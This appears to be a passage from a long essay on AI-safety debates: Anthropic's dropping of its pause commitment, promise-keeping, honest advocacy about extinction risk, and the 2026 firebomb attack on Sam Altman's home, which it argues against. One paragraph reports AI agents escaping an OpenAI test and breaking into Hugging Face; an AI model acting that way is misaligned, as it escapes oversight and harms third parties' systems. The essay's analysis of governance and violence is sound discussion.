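Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. When he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, they answered that any such understanding had been vague, but that he should absolutely hold the company to the RSP. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the weights from state-backed hackers. Habryka had told them that this protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the policy before it paused.

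Habryka's main evidence is a 2023 exchange involving Evan Hubinger, who had argued for a firm rule against fraud after FTX collapsed. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence about pausing and accused the critic of not having read it. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause.

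After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had been describing the lines set in the policy, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought Habryka had taken the exchange out of context, but agreed that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and said this "reflected pretty poor judgement". Hubinger's defence is consistent with his wording, but a person who asks when a company would *actually* pause wants to know what it will do.

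The number of people who relied on the promise is harder to establish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic of using it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter regulation. Thomas conceded that it "definitely played some role" in recruitment. Other critics wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

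A commenter called 1a3orn noticed that critics of the change tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about the greater good. The two sides are closer than this suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to go through with a senseless pause just because it said it would, but he thinks that even after a justified breach, outsiders should treat the company's future "commitments" as statements of intent. Habryka pointed out that there are good consequentialist reasons for holding promise-breakers accountable, since promises soon become worthless if breaking them has no consequences.

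Rob Bensinger, a longtime writer on AI risk, compared the AI companies to FTX. He thought he might have predicted their behaviour better if he had assumed that many people close to EA resembled Bankman-Fried and would rationalize breaking promises with "pretty shallow utilitarian reasoning". The comparison is unfair to version 3.0. Anthropic gave its reasons publicly before it reached the thresholds, and Karnofsky considered how the change would affect regulators, rivals and the company's own honesty. But he also asks people to judge each revision on its merits, with no strong presumption against loosening a commitment. A promise is meant to hold even after the person who made it comes to think that breaking it would be better, and the people judging this revision also stood to gain from loosening the commitment.

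### Christiano's test

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a way to be trustworthy without following fixed rules in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He chooses the action with the best consequences, but when comparing actions he pretends that choosing one causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, quotes Christiano's example of a promise. When Christiano considers breaking a promise, he also counts the harm of the other person having known that he would, because that person would not have relied on him.

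Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a company gained 20 units of good because people believed its promise, and that breaking it now would do 10 units of harm to its reputation. An ordinary consequentialist ignores the 20 because the company already has them. Under his rule, Christiano counts them too, so he would break the promise only if keeping it did more than 30 units of harm.

| Cost of keeping the promise | Ordinary calculation | Christiano's rule |
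|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep | Keep |
| 25 | Break | Keep |
| 50 | Break | Break |

The last row matters because Christiano does not treat promises as absolute. In *Integrity for consequentialists* he writes that having said he will do something "just gets tallied up like any other cost or benefit". If Karnofsky is right that keeping the promise could have meant a pause of years with almost no gain in safety, Anthropic's case may well belong in the last row. If a pause would have alarmed governments or slowed other companies, the net loss from keeping the promise was much smaller and Anthropic should have kept its word. We can't determine which of these is true from Christiano's rule.

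The rule counts much more heavily against the company's conduct in 2023. If Habryka and the new recruits had foreseen version 3.0, employees could not have used the policy to answer their doubts. A company following the rule would have said from the start that it probably wouldn't pause alone. Karnofsky himself did fairly well by this standard. Habryka exempted him from the complaint, calling his statements on the subject clear and consistent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and developed the idea of such policies with him, had also published a suggested escape clause in 2023. The rule also supports announcing the change in February, since people could still act on the news.

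Mowshowitz fears that competitors will be less willing to hold back now that they expect Anthropic to carry on. Karnofsky answers that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slow down, because some would take advantage if others slowed down. By the summer, at least one major rival seemed more open to restraint than his argument implied. After AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that companies might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This doesn't refute Karnofsky, who had denied only that a company would slow down much because of a policy like the RSP.

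### Whether to take the job

The change also affects people whose fear of AI has led them to consider working at Anthropic. Karnofsky made a case for such work in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, and he relies on the same view to defend version 3.0. He thinks modest safety improvements are worth making because he does not believe that disaster is nearly certain without dramatically better measures. People inside a company can make these improvements, other companies can copy them, and governments can more easily require what some developers already do.

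Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help shape Claude's character. In his account of the decision, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined because he thought his work there could do some good.

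Later that month, in a LessWrong post titled *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, Mikhail Samin accused the company's leaders of misleading people and lobbying to weaken regulation. If Samin is right, employees who hope to influence Anthropic depend on leaders who may not keep their word, and the employees' presence makes the company look safer than it is. Version 3.0, released three months later, made the accusation more credible.

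The withdrawal weakened some reasons for joining more than others. Someone who joined because Anthropic would stop when its models became dangerous has lost that reason and should reconsider. Carlsmith still has his reason, because it depends on the value of his own work. But the warning against naive consequentialism is a reason to distrust that sort of personal estimate, particularly when the job pays so well. Habryka remarked that the senior employees he had in mind were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

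People who agree about the danger still make different choices about working at an AI company, probably because they disagree about whether being inside helps. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that the people building AI systems believe those systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years.

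*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an anonymous analysis by CA23 (2026), lists reasons to think it does, including the political influence that comes with commercial success and the company's probable effect on its competitors' safety practices. It also argues that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use for safety research when it matters most. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares (So8res) is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to build it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

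A prospective employee can therefore check whether Anthropic is working for outside limits on itself and its rivals. As a precaution against naive consequentialism, they can also decide before they start what they would refuse to do and what would make them leave, and tell someone outside the company. Both judgements will be harder once they have colleagues and shares there.

### The statement and the delay

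Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause.

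More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Beff Jezos, a leader of the movement to speed up AI, also signed. The list shows that distrust of Anthropic's safety claims is widespread, but it doesn't show that the signatories wanted Anthropic to keep its promise.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models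 to work such as alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Mowshowitz had said in April that he expected Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead, however great the risk. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever did "pause for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

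The delay is arguably a sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. However, investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), although other parts of the announcement may also have affected the price.

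The delay is harder to describe as extended. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Karnofsky, too, had a pause of years in mind when he judged the old policy unworkable. Six weeks is short by comparison, and smaller-scale research continues. As of early December, the delay does not meet the test, though it could if Anthropic is still holding back after January.

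Karnofsky can reasonably cite the delay as a case of Anthropic slowing down without a binding commitment to do so. It also fits Mowshowitz's remark in April that he had more hope of AI companies taking a stand in the present than of their keeping promises to take one later. But Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it held back for as long as safety required.

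Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The gap matches the approach of version 3.0, in which the company does less alone than it recommends for everyone.

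In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company promise not to cross shared limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In February, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". On 4 December, he offered to collaborate on shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pachocki's limits would again be if-then commitments, and Anthropic, having withdrawn its earlier commitment, would have to persuade its rivals that it would keep the new ones.

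## Campaigners on honest speech and violence

Some people who think AI could kill everyone avoid saying so to politicians. They expect to lose influence if they sound extreme, so they talk about smaller dangers and support weaker laws than they would like. Others with the same fear think this is dishonest and doesn't work. Outsiders have asked why anyone with this fear would stop at talking. That question became urgent in April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

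### The case for saying it

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would already have stopped progress towards AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability. Leahy and Alfour wrote that these people also believed there was more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die without a stop, but in public mostly praised responsible scaling policies. As a result, the two kept hearing that hardly anyone in the field wanted a stop.

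This can happen without anyone saying anything false. Suppose 60 of 100 advisers privately want a stop but only ten say so. An official who talks to all 100 will conclude that it is a fringe position. The silent advisers can then cite the official's reaction as evidence that they were right to keep quiet.

Leahy and Alfour admit that a person who starts being honest will lose influence at first. They still say that people should be honest even when they think honesty increases the risk of doom. They argue that deception has more unintended effects than the deceiver expects, and that junior people copy what leaders do. Like Hubinger's case against fraud, this is an argument for a firm rule.

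Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that there is a trade-off. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

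Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. They weren't, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry or a favor to its largest companies. He thinks this was a natural reading, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the evidence fitted both views.

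He has better evidence from the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment on it, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and when he wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly. This suggests that politicians are more willing to hear the blunt message than many advisers assume, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will vote for anything.

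### Lying, omission and emphasis

Leahy and Alfour count hiding a belief as lying when it predictably leads others to believe something false. One reader objected that most people don't use the word that way, and that backing a second-best policy needn't be dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't pretend $15 is what they want.

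In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, one of the two recalls a critic who argued that if leaving things out were lying, the oath witnesses take in court would not need to add "the whole truth". The critic is right that these are separate duties, but courts impose both because a witness can mislead a jury without saying anything false.

An adviser might believe that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, but be more afraid that AI will take over. If she tells a senator that a takeover is unlikely, she is lying. If she says only true things about biological weapons but lets the senator think they are her main worry, she is misleading him by omission. If she begins with biological weapons but makes clear that a takeover worries her more, she is only choosing what to emphasize.

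A commenter on *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* described advisers like her. He did not think they were lying if they failed to volunteer their main fear, but he did think it would be a lie to understate it when asked directly, and he suspected many would. Another commenter gave the example of Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. When a senator asked him what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon, Matheny said he didn't know and went on to recommend standards, audits and controls on computing power. The commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's views, while someone else thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Matheny's reply may have been an honest answer to a question about timing and probability.

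Leahy and Alfour had singled out Paul Christiano for his silence. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said catastrophe would be less likely if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. If so, he was doing what the minimum-wage campaigner does, letting his listeners know both what he would prefer and what he was asking for.

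### The case for tact

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should state their concerns plainly and without shame. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't share it, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. He also thought that a stronger SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass. Soares recalled thinking so too, but he had expected an explicit bill to do more for the public debate.

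Incremental messages also have an advantage with busy people. In *tlevin's Shortform*, tlevin argued in 2024 that the more effective political operators in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and bring the ideal policy closer. Busy policymakers rely on signals of credibility and consensus, so an advocate whose demands sound unreasonable can discredit their associates too. Some advisers therefore worry about newcomers "poisoning the well". An inexperienced campaigner might present a good proposal badly, so that when a respected think tank raises it six months later, staffers have already dismissed it.

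This is a good reason for campaigners to prepare properly, but a weaker reason to conceal what they think. It also gives a small group of insiders a reason to discourage anyone who might say more than they do, which is how the 60 advisers in the earlier example come to sound like ten.

Honesty about AI risk doesn't require everyone to use the same slogan. One participant in the debate under Soares's essay spoke for people who put the risk closer to 25 percent than 90. He said they can't honestly just say "stop", because they can imagine many ways a movement to stop AI would make things worse. He compared just saying "stop" to the way Iranian leftists campaigned to end the Shah's regime without specifying what should replace it.

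Evidence about the general public suggests that campaigners should open with a harm other than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 EA Forum post, describes a randomized trial in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100 and job losses 58. The post also notes that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, while a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures.

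However, people who sign a petition about a data centre may have no interest in pausing AI. A former PauseAI staff member wrote on the EA Forum that he had once expected supporters who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. He changed his mind after about a year there. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art shared PauseAI's material, and nobody responded. He now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does. Politicians may also respond differently from the public. He credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

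A campaigner can follow the trial's advice honestly by opening with jobs or children and still saying what frightens them most. Karnofsky's call for moderation allows this, because it limits what people do for a cause, and people can stay within those limits while holding and voicing alarming beliefs.

### Threats, a firebomb and gunfire

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of alleged threats by Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. The group had committed to nonviolence from the start. Kirchner disappeared after suggesting he might turn violent, and a fellow campaigner phoned AI companies to warn their security teams.

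The attack on Altman's home came five months later. According to FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April and set fire to the top of a gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested him there with incendiary devices, kerosene and a lighter.

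He was also carrying a three-part document that he had apparently written. The first part listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and said that if he was going to advocate killing he "must lead by example". The second discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Prosecutors rely on this document to connect the attack with hatred of AI.

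Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, Newsday (2026) reported.

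His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" (*Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). In June, police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the defendant's hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might be an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (Rodríguez, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

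Two days after the firebomb, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with Altman and there was no sign anyone had targeted his home. Early reports called it a second attack on him, and people still often mention the two incidents together, but the shooting should not count as evidence about campaigners against AI.

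### If extinction is likely, what forbids violence?

After the firebombing, critics said that campaigners who warn about AI but condemn violence either don't believe their own forecasts or are cowards. Most people accept that force can be right when it is the only way to stop a killer. The critics argued that if Altman and a few others are about to kill everyone, it should be right to stop them by force too. One critic added that Yudkowsky already accepted violence in principle. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* had called for an international ban on the largest AI training runs, which governments should enforce by bombing rogue data centres if necessary.

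Mowshowitz answers that violence against AI developers is ineffective and would be immoral even if it worked. These two claims need separate support.

The practical case against violence is strong. Several companies and countries are developing AI, and none of them depends on one person. An attack makes it easier to discredit everyone who warns about AI and gives governments a reason to crack down on dissent. It could also lead governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. But they studied movements for independence or regime change, so their figures apply only loosely to a campaign for regulation.

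Soares wrote after the attack that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Chappell's reasoning about stealing for AI safety leads to the same conclusion, which can be put as a formula. If an attack raises the chance of human survival by *g*, its backlash lowers that chance by *b*, and survival has the value *V*, then the effect on the future is worth

(*g* − *b*)*V*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying one company raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points and the backlash lowers it by 0.5. The attack then lowers the chance by 0.4 points, before counting the victims. If *V* is a thousand times larger, so is the expected loss. Anyone who concludes from "everything is at stake" that "anything is justified" has assumed that *g* is bigger than *b*.

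But some people will be convinced that it is bigger. The practical argument fails for them, so the case against violence has to rest on the moral argument. Killing in defence of others is usually considered justified only if an attack is under way or about to happen and nothing else can stop it. A contested forecast about a technology doesn't meet this condition, especially while people can still vote, sue, strike and lobby. Yudkowsky, who titled his response to the attack *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, can support a treaty without contradicting this argument. Governments can announce a law in advance, apply it to every company and let people challenge it in court, while a private attacker decides alone who deserves to die.

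Some critics complained that campaigners had called violence ineffective without adding that they would reject it even if it worked. Mowshowitz finds this standard absurd. He says people stress that violence is ineffective because this is less obvious than its immorality, which nearly everyone already accepts. His explanation is fair to most campaigners. But many people near the movement are consequentialists, and listeners can reasonably want them to state the moral objection too.

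A consequentialist can't easily say that an attack would be wrong even if it really did save the world. But they can adopt a firm rule against violence, as Hubinger did against fraud. In practice the rule protects people, because anyone considering an attack has only an estimate of its consequences. Justifying the rule requires a reason to distrust that estimate, and Yudkowsky had offered one long before the attack.

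### Yudkowsky's argument from corrupted hardware

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky begins by arguing that, among our ancestors, people who gained power tended to leave more descendants. Those who sincerely believed they were taking over for the good of the tribe were more convincing than those who knew they were cheating. Evolution therefore favoured people who find noble reasons for seizing an advantage, believe them, and then use the advantage largely for themselves. They can't detect the problem by examining their motives, because the motives feel sincere.

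When someone concludes that everyone would benefit if he broke the rules and took control, that conclusion is evidence that his reasoning has gone wrong. Yudkowsky calls such faulty reasoning "running on corrupted hardware." He recommends a rule that sounds paradoxical: for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

Chappell's archer also allows for his own unreliability, but Yudkowsky describes an error that is always in the same direction. Checking a calculation again can reduce random mistakes, but a biased person who checks again will probably find the same noble reasons, perhaps with better arguments for them. Other people can help if they don't share that person's interest or ideology.

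The argument also applies to softened speech. An adviser might conclude that she must hide her beliefs to gain influence, which she will then use well. This is the sort of conclusion Yudkowsky distrusts. Leahy and Alfour accuse such people of "lying for personal gain", which is too harsh if they want the influence for everyone's sake. On Yudkowsky's account, though, their reasoning is suspect even if their motives are sincere.

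The standard hard case is a thought experiment in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky replies that a human can't have the certainty that the example requires. He allows that killing the one could be right in a society of AIs without human corruption, but he won't extend that answer to himself. He admits that this looks like a dodge. His reply is a reasonable answer about how to act, but it doesn't settle the moral question. He does not claim that the rules are right in themselves.

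The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 are a harder case for this argument, because most people think they were right. They too had reasoned their way to breaking a grave rule, and under this argument that was a reason to doubt their conclusion. But other evidence can outweigh that doubt. The mass murder was already happening, so they didn't need to forecast it, and the regime had abolished every lawful way of removing Hitler. A person planning to attack an AI company in 2026 would be relying on a forecast and would still have lawful ways to oppose the company.

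Lying to the police of such a regime to protect a hidden family is an easier case. The lie endangers the liar instead of bringing them power, so the bias Yudkowsky describes gives little reason to distrust it.

The argument about biased reasoning is weaker for a man who expects to die or go to prison for an attack, because he doesn't seem to be seizing an advantage. He may want to be a hero, which could have been an advantage among our ancestors, but the argument was made for people who want power and fits Bankman-Fried better than a would-be martyr. And if Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, it is doubtful that any argument about biased reasoning could have persuaded him.

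### Certainty and the words that feed it

Excessive certainty explains the would-be martyr more convincingly than ambition does. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, published in February 2026, discusses how certainty removes restraint. People who think they may be wrong have a reason to consult others, prefer reversible steps and leave their opponents alive to correct them, all of which someone who is certain sees only as delay.

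Certainty about extinction would not be enough to justify an attack. The attacker would also have to be right that the attack would slow AI down, that the delay would last, that no peaceful method would do as well, and that the backlash wouldn't cancel the gain. A fanatic becomes confident of these four claims because he is confident about extinction. Suppose instead that an attacker is 95 percent sure of extinction and gives each of the other claims an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is 0.95 × 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

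Campaigners can encourage violence without recommending it. According to Mowshowitz, Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server on Discord. None of them explicitly called for violence, he had no formal role in the group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Mowshowitz doesn't hold PauseAI responsible for everyone who posts there, and he notes that nobody knows whether its rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama or whether he joined because he already agreed with it. He still wants PauseAI to be more careful with its language.

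Some commentators went further and blamed anyone who promotes the idea that AI could end humanity. If campaigners accepted this view, they would have to keep quiet about the danger whether or not it was real, and politicians would not hear the warning that Leahy, Alfour and Soares want to give them.

Mowshowitz instead separates forecasts from accusations. He thinks people who believe that anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone should say so, because it is a claim about cause and effect. But he wants them to stop calling developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think these statements are accurate. This limits candour only a little, since a politician who hears the forecast without the accusation still learns what the speaker expects to happen and what they want done about it.
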